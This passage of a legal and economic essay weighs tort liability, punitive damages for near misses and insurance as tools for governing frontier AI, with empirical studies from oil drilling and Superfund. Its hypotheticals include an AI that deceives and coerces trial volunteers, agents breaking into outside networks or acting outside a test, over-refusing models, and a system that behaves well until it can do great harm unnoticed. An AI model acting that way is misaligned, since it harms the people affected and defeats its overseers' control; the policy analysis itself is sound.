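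Ramakrishnan would object to such a statute too, because a strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model does but receives only part of the benefit. In his example, a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever a user asked and then overdosed, it would make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if its decision to let the model answer was unjustified.

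Weil answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that the government should subsidize activities that benefit others, not excuse those who carry them out from paying for harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change whether a developer answers any particular question. A developer with a large research grant would still save money by refusing to discuss the medicine. The government would have to subsidize each type of useful answer separately, which he considers unworkable.

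His objection has less force against strict liability for catastrophes alone, because such a law would cover few overdoses. It matters more for cybersecurity. A model that finds flaws in software helps both hospitals repair them and criminals exploit them. A strictly liable developer would pay for the attacks but earn nothing extra for those it helped prevent.

### How much tort law should be expected to do

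Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to choose one. Besides the limit on what a company can pay, they point out that cases take years, and most settle before a court has decided anything that could guide other developers. They add that the developers that most underestimate the danger are the least deterred, and so may release the most, and that judges and juries depend on expert witnesses, many of whom have close ties to the industry. They still think tort law should fill the gap until regulation comes. After that, it should support regulation, because courts treat the violation of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence.

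Weil replied that regulators have to estimate the same risks, but with less information. A jury can examine how a system failed, while a regulator must set rules before the failure. Regulators are good at making companies adopt proven precautions but bad at making them look for new ones. The slowness of courts matters less if a legislature announces the rules in advance. He proposed compulsory insurance for overconfident developers, and punitive damages after near misses to address harm too large for a developer to pay for.

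The jury's better information helps only if a failure has already happened and a court and a solvent defendant still exist afterward. Weil accepts this, and concedes that developers may take too much risk even under his scheme if dangerous systems are unlikely to cause small accidents before large ones. He also concedes that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent large ones.

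In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil listed further gaps. If a developer publishes details of its model that help its rivals catch up, and the leading companies then hurry and take less care, no court would hold the developer that published them liable for a disaster that followed. Liability also gives companies little reason to fund safety research that every company can copy. It barely affects governments, and developers might move to countries with weaker rules.

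The two sides are closer than "centerpiece" and "gap-filler" suggest. Van der Merwe and colleagues recommended further study of strict liability and compulsory insurance. Weil accepted that published weights might need direct regulation, and that developers might need government help against foreign hackers. Ramakrishnan now considers regulation urgent, but he recalls in his Yale article that in 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged.

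### When a jury should hear the case

In most negligence cases, if the victim has no evidence of what the defendant did wrong, a judge will end the case before a jury decides it. Such evidence against a frontier developer is expensive to find and interpret. Ramakrishnan observes that many of the people who could explain it to a jury used to work for developers, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

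He proposes that a victim who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Courts could define a malfunction as behavior that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, that violates clear expectations of safety, or that contradicts the developer's specific intentions for the model. In the milder version, the jury may, but need not, infer carelessness from the malfunction. In the stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves that it took reasonable care.

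The shipping company's case would easily reach a jury, because breaking into its systems would be a crime if a person did it. The epidemic case is harder, because answering a stranger's biology questions is not necessarily a crime. A developer that had trained its model to refuse such questions could hardly deny that answering them was a malfunction, but one that had never tried to prevent such answers might seem better off. Ramakrishnan deals with this by including intentions that a careful developer would have had, but a court would then have to decide what those were, which is part of what the rule was supposed to avoid.

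Ramakrishnan's rule could still help more in a first disaster than the AI LEAD Act's inference of a defect, because the court looks at what the model did. The Act's inference depends on knowing what ordinarily causes such accidents.

The malfunction rule's effect on deterrence depends on how often juries make mistakes. In the earlier example, the biology filter saved the developer $125 million a year under negligence, where victims won a quarter of the time, and about $190 million under strict liability, where they won three-quarters of the time. Suppose the malfunction rule raised the victims' success rate under negligence to a half. The filter would then save the developer $250 million a year if juries always excused developers that had installed it. If juries wrongly found against those developers a quarter of the time, the saving would fall to about $190 million, the same as under strict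 liability.

### Whether liability discourages developers from looking for danger

A developer can fix only the dangers it knows about, but a test that finds a danger also produces evidence against the developer. A report that a model can help with viruses would help victims prove causation. It would also show that the developer knew of the risk, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that liability therefore gives developers a reason not to investigate dangers or disclose what they find. Bad publicity already gives companies in many industries such a reason. But regulators can require car and chemical makers to test or report, while frontier developers face much less oversight.

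The following example tests this argument under both liability rules. Suppose a new agent has a 20% chance of having a hidden flaw, and a flawed agent has a 1% chance of causing a $300 million break-in during the year. The expected harm is $600,000. A test that would reveal the flaw costs $100,000, and a partial repair that halves the risk costs $400,000. Testing the agent, and repairing it if it is flawed, costs $180,000 on average and prevents $300,000 of expected harm. The developer should therefore test, but whether it does depends on what happens in court.

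| Rule and victims' chances | Developer's expected cost if it tests | If it does not test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability; victims always win | $480,000 | $600,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability; victims always win if test records exist, but a third of the time if not | $480,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Negligence; victims never win against a developer that tested and made the repair, but win a third of the time against one that did not test | $180,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
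| Negligence; the same, except that victims win half the time against a developer that tested and made the repair | $330,000 | $200,000 | No |

Strict liability encourages testing if victims can prove their case without the developer's records, while negligence encourages it if juries give developers enough credit for having tested. Neither rule is reliably better, which is close to Ramakrishnan's conclusion. In 2024, he and his co-authors listed a switch to strict liability among possible remedies for this problem. He now thinks it would be a partial remedy at best, because evidence of bad conduct would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering.

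Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability could encourage riskier releases. When people use a model through its developer's servers, the developer's logs can link a cyberattack to that model. If the developer publishes the weights, the victims may never learn which model the attacker used, which gives the developer a reason to publish. A jury in a negligence case might find publishing careless, but Ramakrishnan writes that under strict liability nothing offsets the temptation. That is an overstatement, because a strictly liable developer would also have to count any additional attacks. But if publishing doubled the expected harm and cut the victims' chance of tracing an attack from 80% to 20%, the developer's expected damages would still fall by half.

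Kierans and colleagues argue the opposite, that thorough documentation protects careful developers by helping them prove they followed recognized standards. They cite nuclear security research, based on consultations with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that records of good governance can significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to obtain. They also point out that the aviation industry has kept innovating under strict rules on documenting software.

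This is some evidence that courts give companies credit for testing. But nuclear operators and aircraft makers already have to keep many of these records, so their experience does not show that AI developers would create them voluntarily. Documentation also protects a developer only if it acts on what it finds. A developer that found a serious flaw and released the model anyway would have been safer in court without the test.

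Lawsuits can also reveal information. Victims' lawyers look for internal records, and Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private lawsuits helped start some car recalls. So liability might reduce what developers learn while increasing what the public learns about them. Negligence has an advantage here because victims must investigate the developer's conduct to win. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would lose part of that advantage, though lawyers seeking punitive damages would still have a reason to investigate.

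Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that failed to investigate a risk. In the example, doubling the damages owed by a developer that had not tested would raise its expected cost to $400,000, enough to make it test under negligence even if victims won half their cases against developers that had tested. Under strict liability, legislatures would have to triple the damages, because testing would cost the developer $480,000 if its records always led to a verdict against it. He also suggests making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent experts to look for risks of that type. This could influence the directors even if the company could not pay.

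He doubts that such changes would be enough, partly because liability can make a developer more reckless after a first disaster. A company that expects to lose everything in court has little more to lose, and may rush to release a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive. He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and to let independent experts or officials check that they do.

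### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Court rulings will show whether victims can get to a jury by arguing that releasing a model was itself careless. Settlements could show whether test records raise or lower what developers pay, although most settlements are secret. Researchers could compare the safety tests that developers publish before and after a lawsuit, but a developer might keep testing and publish less. If one state adopted strict liability, researchers could check whether models refused more medical questions there than in other states, unless developers changed their models everywhere. No US regulator has overseen frontier models long enough to settle the factual dispute over whether regulators can keep up with AI.

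Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Weil believes whoever creates a risk should pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Ramakrishnan gives more weight to patients and other users who would lose a helpful tool if developers became too cautious. Evidence could show how many diagnoses a more cautious model would miss, but not how many missed diagnoses are worth accepting to avoid a one in a million chance of an epidemic. Ramakrishnan also thinks it may be wrong to make a victim with a strong case spend more on proof so that the public can learn about the industry. Someone concerned only with preventing the next disaster might find that acceptable.

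## Punitive damages for near misses

Ramakrishnan's extra damages would punish a developer for failing to investigate a risk, while Gabriel Weil wants courts to charge developers for the risk itself. A court cannot collect full damages after a disaster that bankrupts the developer, but it can after a near miss, an incident that does little enough harm for the developer to compensate but comes from a failing that could have caused a catastrophe. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts add punitive damages in near-miss cases for the catastrophe that the developer risked. If this worked, the judgment-proof problem would matter much less, because developers would pay for disasters in advance.

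Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. Weil thinks the developer was lucky, because it could not have been confident beforehand that its system's willingness to deceive people would come to light over something as small as one trial.

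### Working out the award

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages that one plaintiff should receive:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

Suppose a developer tests an agent with hacking skills on a poorly sealed network. The agent has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking into an outside company and doing $50 million of damage, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a cyberattack that costs $10 trillion.

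| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Expected harm from outcomes too large to compensate | $1 billion (1 in 10,000 × $10 trillion) |
| *CP* | This plaintiff's compensatory damages | $50 million |
| *CT* | Expected harm from all outcomes small enough to compensate | $5 million (1 in 10 × $50 million) |
| *EP* | How far precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the large risk | 1 |
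| *EA* | The average of that figure over all the compensable harms | 1 |
| *S* | Punitive damages for this plaintiff | $10 billion |

The award has to be 200 times the compensation because the developer pays only if the break-in happens. A 1 in 10 chance of paying $10 billion is an expected cost of $1 billion, which equals the expected harm from the large cyberattack.

The award also gives the developer the right incentive to take care. If better isolation halved the chance of the large attack, *N* would fall to $500 million and the award to $5 billion. The developer would then save $500 million in expected punitive damages, the same amount society would gain. With compensatory damages alone, a developer with $500 billion would save only $25 million.

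*EP* and *EA* are elasticities. The elasticity is 1 if a precaution that halves the expected small harm also halves the large risk, and 0.2 if it cuts the large risk by only 10%. Suppose the same agent also handles billing and has a 1 in 10 chance of overcharging customers by $50 million. Isolating the network would reduce the risks of the break-in and the large attack by the same percentage, but accounting checks that halved the expected overcharging would cut the risk of the large attack by only 10%. The average elasticity is then 0.6, and *CT* is $10 million.

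| Accident | *EP* | *EP / EA* | Punitive damages | Multiple of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 1 | 1.67 | $8.33 billion | 167 |
| Overcharging | 0.2 | 0.33 | $1.67 billion | 33 |

The developer still expects to pay $1 billion in total, but most of that now comes from the break-in. Without the weight, each accident would cost it $5 billion. But the weight only divides the damages among accidents. If overcharging were the only small accident the agent could cause, *EP* would equal *EA*, and the customers would collect the full $10 billion for a billing error. A court would need to find some minimum connection between the two risks before applying the formula.

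Weil's clinical trial example doesn't account for the chance that the near miss would not have happened. In the example, 100 people each suffer $100,000 of harm, and deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, for an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would award each person $20 million in punitive damages, or $2 billion in total. That makes the developer pay for the whole risk only if the near miss was certain to happen. The problem arises because Weil defines *CT* as expected harm but then suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did. If a court did this in the break-in case, *CT* would be $50 million and the award $1 billion. The developer would expect to pay $100 million, a tenth of what it should.

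Dividing by the chance of the near miss creates a different problem, because the rarer the near miss, the larger the award must be. A developer with $500 billion could pay the right amount for this $1 billion risk only if the near miss had at least a 1 in 500 chance of happening. In general, if the disaster would cause N times as much harm as the developer can pay for, the near miss must be at least N times as likely as the disaster. N is 20 for this developer and almost 1,700 for one worth $6 billion. Even the award for the 1 in 10 break-in would bankrupt the smaller developer.

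The formula works even less well for human extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people come to $80 quadrillion, so even a one in a million chance is an expected loss of $80 billion. A developer with $500 billion could pay damages that cover that risk only if the chance of a near miss were at least 16%. Existing law might also value the deaths at less than $80 quadrillion. Weil told AXRP that in almost every state, nobody can sue for the value that a dead person's life had to them, so a court that applied the usual rules strictly would value a quick and painless extinction at zero. He doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would do so, but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

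### What courts now allow

The victims of the break-in would first have to qualify for punitive damages. Courts normally require malice or recklessness, and the developer in the example was only careless. If its staff had predicted the escape and it ran the test anyway, a jury might call that reckless. In Weil's theory, the developer's state of mind should not matter, because a disaster that nobody can pay for weakens deterrence either way. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument in the 1990s about harm that goes undetected, and courts did not follow them. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to follow him either.

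The Constitution limits the amount of punitive damages. The leading case is *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1996. BMW had repainted a damaged car and sold it as new, which cost the buyer about $4,000, and Alabama's courts awarded him $2 million in punitive damages. The justices overturned the award because BMW had no fair notice of so severe a penalty. They told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct.

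In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a $145 million punitive award against an insurer that had treated its customers in bad faith and caused them $1 million of harm. The Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and that when the compensation is substantial, the limit may be equal to it. For the $50 million break-in, punitive damages of nine times the compensation would be $450 million. The developer would expect to pay $45 million in punitive damages for a risk that should cost it $1 billion. If punitive damages could not exceed the compensation, it would expect to pay $5 million.

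The same case poses another problem for Weil's formula. Utah's highest court had justified the award partly on the ground that State Farm would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases. That is close to the reasoning behind the formula, under which a court awards more damages now because it will usually be unable to award any. The US Supreme Court held that the Utah court's argument had little to do with the harm the plaintiffs had suffered.

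Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a plaintiff with $19,000 in actual damages. TXO had tried to cheat the plaintiff out of oil and gas royalties, and the justices compared the award with the millions the plaintiff would have lost if the scheme had succeeded. So a court can count harm that never happened. But in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that it had meant potential harm to the plaintiff. A jury may treat danger to the public as evidence that the conduct was reprehensible, but it may not punish the defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Almost all of the $10 trillion in Weil's calculation would fall on such people.

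The hacked company could argue that the large attack might have destroyed its own business too. If that business was worth $3 billion, a $10 billion award would be little more than three times the company's potential loss. The developer would answer that *TXO* concerned harm "likely to result" from the conduct, which hardly describes a 1 in 10,000 chance. The hacked company could also argue that the Supreme Court's reasons for protecting Philip Morris do not apply. Other smokers had their own claims, with facts the jury never heard and Philip Morris had no chance to dispute. Nobody else can sue over a cyberattack that never happened, and the developer could dispute its probability at trial. The second argument is better, but lower courts would still have to get around the plain words of the Philip Morris decision.

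*Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008) arose from the wreck of the *Exxon Valdez* oil tanker off Alaska. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Cuts Back Further on Punitive Damages* reported that the Supreme Court limited punitive damages for reckless conduct in maritime cases to the amount of compensatory damages. The Court cut the award against Exxon from $2.5 billion to $507 million and criticized the "stark unpredictability" of punitive awards.

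| Case | Compensation | Punitive award | Multiple | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TXO* | $19,000 | $10 million | 526 | Upheld |
| *BMW* | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 | Overturned |
| *State Farm* | $1 million | $145 million | 145 | Overturned |
| *Philip Morris* | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 | Sent back to Oregon's courts |
| *Exxon* | $507 million | $2.5 billion | 5 | Cut to $507 million |
| The break-in, under Weil's formula | $50 million | $10 billion | 200 | |

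Oregon's highest court later reinstated the award against Philip Morris on a point of state procedure, so the limits are not absolute. But Philip Morris had deceived smokers for decades about a product that killed them, while the developer in the example ran one bad test.

### What Congress could change

Judges created the malice requirement, so Congress could drop it for claims under a federal AI statute. Congress could also override the *Exxon* limit, which the justices adopted as a rule of maritime law because no statute covered the point. For that reason, Ginsburg (2008) distinguished *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* from the Court's constitutional decisions on punitive damages.

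The constitutional limits are harder to change, because the Fifth Amendment binds Congress to due process as the Fourteenth binds the states. A federal statute could still help by publishing the formula years before any accident, which would answer much of the complaint about notice, as Weil told AXRP. It would also remove the concern in *BMW* that one state might impose its policy on the others. Courts also defer more to penalties set by a legislature. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty under an Arkansas statute against a railroad that had overcharged a passenger by 66 cents. The penalty was more than 100 times the loss, but the legislature had fixed the range in dollars and the sum was small. A formula that let a jury arrive at $10 billion would be much harder to defend, and Congress could not simply repeal the *Philip Morris* rule on harm to strangers.

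A fixed multiplier would be easier to defend in court. Federal law already triples damages for antitrust violations and racketeering. But tripling the compensation for the break-in would add only $100 million, or $10 million in expected cost, which is 1% of the expected harm from the large attack. A larger multiplier would still encourage the wrong precautions, because it depends only on harm that occurred. The developer could halve its expected punitive damages by halving only the chance of the break-in, but halving only the chance of the $10 trillion attack would not reduce them at all.

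The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a middle course, in which the multiplier rises with each item that applies on a checklist of ways an AI system might become able to kill everyone. If the law tripled the award for each of five items and all five applied, the defendant would owe 243 times the compensation. Weil objected on AXRP that the weights are arbitrary and that many items are matters of degree. He would accept a statutory formula if juries could easily estimate the numbers in it, but he did not think anyone had such a formula yet.

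Civil penalties avoid the problem of harm to people outside the case, since the government sues on behalf of the public, and they do not require an injury. For example, nobody appears to have lost money over the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed, so *CP* and Weil's award would both be zero. A penalty for letting a model act outside its test would still apply. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, but the government could more easily defend a schedule of penalties that rose with the danger of the failure than a jury's estimate of one disaster. The penalties would have to be far larger than those now under discussion. Senator Blackburn's draft would penalize developers $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, and only if they refuse to take part in testing.

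Weil would also consider sending part of each punitive award to a fund for AI safety. This would reduce the incentive for people to risk a small injury from AI in the hope of a large award. But the Supreme Court has exempted punitive damages from the ban on excessive fines only where the government takes no share, so the ban might apply to awards shared with the fund.

None of the federal bills discussed earlier is known to authorize damages for a catastrophe that did not happen. The data bill's punitive damages apply only to misuse of personal data, and published accounts of the Hawley-Murphy bill, the CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act mention no damages for near misses. Weil was still presenting the idea in February 2026, in a talk advertised by Harvard College (2026). He concedes, however, that American legislatures nearly always change tort law to limit liability rather than extend it.

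### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

A jury applying the formula would have to estimate *N*. Weil suggests using two sets of model tests, one to estimate the chance that the system was capable of a particular catastrophe and another to estimate the chance that it would cause one if it could. If each chance were 1 in 100, multiplying them would give the 1 in 10,000 in the example. Adding up the probabilities of the catastrophes that the testers had thought of would give a minimum, because they would have missed some.

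The jury would have to estimate the danger as a reasonable developer would have seen it before the accident. By the trial, everyone would know that the break-in had not led to a $10 trillion attack, but also that the agent would break into computers. Neither fact was available when the developer started the test. Weil would let experts use the accident to identify the right scenarios, but not to change their estimates of how likely those scenarios were. Jurors would find this separation difficult. It also weakens his claim that juries know more than regulators, since jurors would have to set aside part of what they know.

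Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects such estimates to be improvised and to vary widely between courts. In the break-in case, a jury that accepted 1 in 10,000 would award $10 billion, while one that accepted one in a million would award $100 million. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by at least that much. Weil answers that regulators have to estimate the same risks. That is true, but a jury needs a more precise estimate because the formula uses it to set the award. If better isolation cost $1 million and halved the risk, it would be worth buying at either estimate, so a regulator could require it without choosing between them.

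Weil's argument that juries need only be right on average holds for awards well within the developer's means, but not for the largest risks, where an award could exceed everything the developer has. Suppose the right award is $300 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $600 billion or nothing. A developer with $500 billion can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay $250 billion instead of $300 billion.

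Trout also calls the signal to developers noisy and indirect. A developer that cannot tell which precautions a jury will credit may prefer to hire better lawyers. A developer facing a $10 billion award would probably pay for both lawyers and precautions, but good lawyers make precautions less valuable. If they could persuade juries to cut every award by 90%, the isolation that would have saved the developer $500 million in expected punitive damages would save it only $50 million. Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee before each large training run, based on a survey of experts. Setting the fee would still involve guesswork, but developers would know the amount in advance.

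### Hidden incidents and disasters without warning

Weil concedes that a developer could also reduce what it owes by preventing small accidents without addressing the larger danger. His formula partly guards against this if the court divides by the chance of the near miss, a step his own example leaves out. Suppose the developer halves the chance of the break-in to 1 in 20 and does nothing about the larger attack. If the court divides by the chance of the near miss, the award doubles to $20 billion and the developer still expects to pay $1 billion. If the court uses the harm actually done, the award stays at $1 billion and the developer's expected payment falls from $100 million to $50 million, even though the risk of catastrophe is unchanged.

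Even the correct version fails if the developer makes near misses rare enough. If the chance of a near miss were 1 in 1,000, the right award would be $1 trillion. A developer with $500 billion could pay only half of that, so its expected payment would fall to $500 million. If it eliminated near misses, it would pay nothing.

Concealing a near miss costs a developer less than preventing one. A developer that would owe $10 billion instead of $50 million has 200 times as much reason not to tell a hacked company that its agent was responsible. Secret settlements are a smaller problem, because a victim with an even chance of winning $10 billion would be unlikely to settle for $50 million. The developer would still pay heavily, though other developers would learn less from the case. Punitive damages for near misses therefore need to come with a duty to report incidents, backed by penalties large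 enough to outweigh the gain from silence.

Some catastrophes might come without any near miss. In the worst case, a capable system behaves well until it can do great harm and get away with it. Weil still expects some warnings. A system might have no goal beyond finishing one task, so getting caught afterward would not deter it, or it might try to seize resources before it was strong enough to succeed. The rule can work before a developer has such an incident, as long as the developer thinks one is likely. If developers and their insurers are confident that no near miss will precede a catastrophe, the rule will not restrain them, and Weil would rely on other policies.

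The break-ins by OpenAI's and Google's models in 2026 suggest that near misses are common for at least one route to catastrophe, because a court could infer the risk of a larger cyberattack from either one. Courts would have fewer such cases for biological weapons. A terrorist who asks a model for help but fails to make a virus injures nobody and may never be discovered, so the first person with a claim against the developer could be a victim of an epidemic.

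## Statistical studies of liability and precaution in other industries

Nobody can test Shavell's model or Weil's proposal for punitive damages on AI disasters, but economists have tried to measure what difference liability rules made in other industries. Oil wells, chemical plants, fuel tanks and hospitals have caused many thousands of accidents under different rules.

The main difficulty is that liability rules are rarely the only difference between the companies or states being compared. Small drilling companies leave more pollution behind than large ones, but they may also have less experience and worse wells. A state with strict liability may have adopted it because it already had many spills. The better studies therefore compare similar companies when a change in the law affected only some of them, or affected them at different times.

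### A bonding rule for Texas oil wells

The best test came from Texas, where the legislature in June 2001 required every oil and gas producer to hold a bond. A bond is usually an insurer's promise to pay the state if the producer goes out of business and leaves pollution or unplugged wells behind. Before the change, producers with clean records could pay $100 a year instead, and most producers did.

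Many of these companies could not have paid for a serious accident. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) reports that Texas had 5,302 producers in 2001, most with revenue below $1 million a year. A blowout, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, can cost tens of millions of dollars. During 2001 and 2002, regulators imposed $5.2 million in penalties but collected only $1.7 million, mostly because the companies that owed the rest had closed and had no assets.

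The bonds were small, at $2 per foot of well depth or $25,000 for up to ten wells, but insurers charged according to risk. A sound company typically paid 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value each year. One with weak finances or a bad safety record could pay 15% and have to put up collateral. On a $25,000 bond, a 2% rate costs $500 a year and a 15% rate costs $3,750.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) compared producers that the rule reached at different times. A producer needed a bond from its first license renewal after February 2002, and its renewal month depended on when it had first registered, often many years earlier. A producer that renewed in March therefore needed a bond almost a year before one that renewed in February. Both faced the same oil price and economy, so if more of the March group closed, the bond was the likely reason.

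The table gives the share of producers that left the industry each year, counting from March to February.

| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

These rates come from the online appendix to Boomhower's study. He estimates that the rule itself raised the exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points, and he found no similar jump in neighboring Louisiana. Exits fell below their old level in 2003, so some of these companies may have left only a little earlier than they would have without the rule. Higher oil prices could also explain the fall.

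The companies that left were more likely to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their output by about 5%. The same calculation for the three years before and the three years after showed no measurable change.

Pollution also fell. Departing producers went from abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month to about 3, and violations of water protection rules fell by roughly 23%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations fell among small drillers but not large ones. This fits Shavell's model, because large drillers could already pay for the harm they caused.

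Blowouts are the closest thing in the study to a disaster, and the evidence on them is weaker. They fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The margin of error on the 51% runs from about 5% to 97%. Small producers probably cannot account for that large a fall, because in his earlier figures the smallest companies, which together pumped a fifth of the state's oil and gas, had only about 40% of the blowouts. Either large companies improved as well, although the rule cost them little, or something else made drilling safer. The 40% is uncertain too, because he had trouble matching blowouts to companies.

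The fall in abandoned wells is easier to attribute to the rule, but it is less relevant to catastrophes. Every producer knows it will eventually have to plug its wells, and using bankruptcy to avoid that cost is a different decision from accepting a small chance of an explosion.

The timing of the rule also makes the result on exits harder to interpret. In 2003 some Texas legislators wanted to weaken the rule. According to the Texas House Research Organization, their supporters argued that small producers had been unable to get bonds at a reasonable price since the September 11 attacks in 2001. If they were right, the rule also drove out some producers that were safe enough to deserve a bond.

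The improvement did not solve the problem permanently. Producers who bond their wells one by one still pay for cover of $2 a foot, about an eighth of the average plugging cost, which had reached about $16 a foot by 2024 (Oil & Gas Watch, *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*). In 2025 the head of the state regulator said that companies were abandoning wells faster than the state could plug them (The Texas Tribune, 2025, *Texas has thousands of abandoned oil and gas wells*). By May 2026 the bill for the abandoned wells had reached a record $202 million (Cowan, 2026, *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*). A dollar amount in an AI statute could become outdated much faster, because AI models and the harm they could do are changing more quickly than the cost of plugging wells.

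### Parent companies and toxic waste

The Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* had the opposite effect to the Texas rule, making it easier for companies to leave their debts to others. The case concerned when a parent company must pay for an insolvent subsidiary under Superfund, the federal law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites.

Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent company was liable for its subsidiary's pollution. In seven regional circuits, a parent could be liable if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some of them, if it had the power to control it. In the other four, a parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. Parents in the seven circuits therefore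 gained protection that parents elsewhere already had.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to study 6,953 parent companies and their plants from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants in the seven circuits with plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals, so that a change in a parent's finances or in demand for a chemical would affect both groups. After the decision, toxic pollution of the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the newly protected plants, relative to the others. It did not rise at plants in the same circuits that had no parent company. If a local recession or a change in public attitudes had caused the increase, pollution should have risen at those plants too.

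Akey and Appel also measured precautions directly, which few of these studies do. Plants in the seven circuits made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production process, such as modifying equipment. Their output and employment did not measurably change, so they polluted more because they took less care, not because they produced more. The increase was concentrated in financially weak subsidiaries, whose parents had the most to gain from the ruling. Investors seem to have noticed, because shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time of the oral argument.

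This study is more relevant to frontier developers than the Texas one because it includes large corporations. Pollution rose by about 17% at subsidiaries of publicly traded companies, well above the average increase for all subsidiaries. A rich company also takes less care when the law lets it confine a loss to a subsidiary that cannot pay. The Superfund evidence suggests that a $3 trillion company would spend less on the safety of its riskiest AI tests if it moved them into a subsidiary with $5 billion.

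The direction of the effect is more certain than the exact percentages. Akey and Appel's 2018 draft had put the overall increase at 10%. About 85% of the plants' reports show no ground pollution, and the study's formula treats a rise from zero to one pound as equal to a rise from 1,000 pounds to 2,001. Akey and Appel also found an increase among plants that had already been polluting the ground, so the result does not depend on the zeros alone. With only eleven circuits, the study has few independent comparisons, though the result held when they removed any one circuit.

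The Superfund law made "operators" liable without defining when a parent company was one, and in *Bestfoods* the Supreme Court filled the gap with ordinary principles of corporate law. Congress could prevent the same outcome in an AI bill by making a parent liable for damages owed by any developer it controls.

### Moving the danger to smaller companies

A company that faces larger damages can become safer or have another firm do its dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards such as workplace exposure to chemicals that cause cancer decades later. The long delay gives a company time to hand the hazardous task to a small firm, which may have closed by the time workers fall ill. Courts and regulators began enforcing liability for such diseases more aggressively in the 1970s, and Ringleb and Wiggins linked this change to a rise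 in the number of small corporations entering risky industries.

Boomhower objects that such comparisons can mislead because dangerous industries differ from safe ones in many other ways. Small firms might have multiplied in those industries because of new technology or lower costs. His own finding that small producers left when Texas took away part of their advantage makes the theory more believable. But it shows only that small firms gain from being unable to pay, and not that large firms set them up for that purpose.

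Alberini and Austin (2002) reached a similar conclusion in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which compared releases of toxic pollution in states with and without strict liability for polluters. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of releases, but in the states that had it, smaller firms were associated with more releases. Alberini and Austin suggest that small firms in those states may have specialized in riskier processes. They did not find that the number of small firms had necessarily grown, which is some evidence against the broader claim by Ringleb and Wiggins.

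The result on strict liability depends on how the economists treat states' reasons for adopting it. If states with many spills are the ones that adopt strict liability, a simple comparison will make the rule look ineffective or even harmful. Austin and Alberini (2001) found the reduction only when their model allowed for this influence. An earlier version of the study (Alberini and Austin 1999) used state totals from 1987 to 1995. States did not adopt strict liability at random. In *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon*, Alberini and Austin suggest that states may have seen it as better suited to industrial waste than to mining, and that some may have been attracted by the presence of wealthy defendants. An estimate that appears only after correcting for such influences is only as reliable as the correction, so this is weaker evidence than the change in Texas.

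In *Growing Out of Trouble?*, Gormley and Matsa (2010) found that companies exposed to a large new liability risk tended to grow by buying other businesses. The purchases gave them more to lose but did not in themselves reduce the original danger, and managers may have made them mainly to protect their own jobs.

### Insurance for underground fuel tanks

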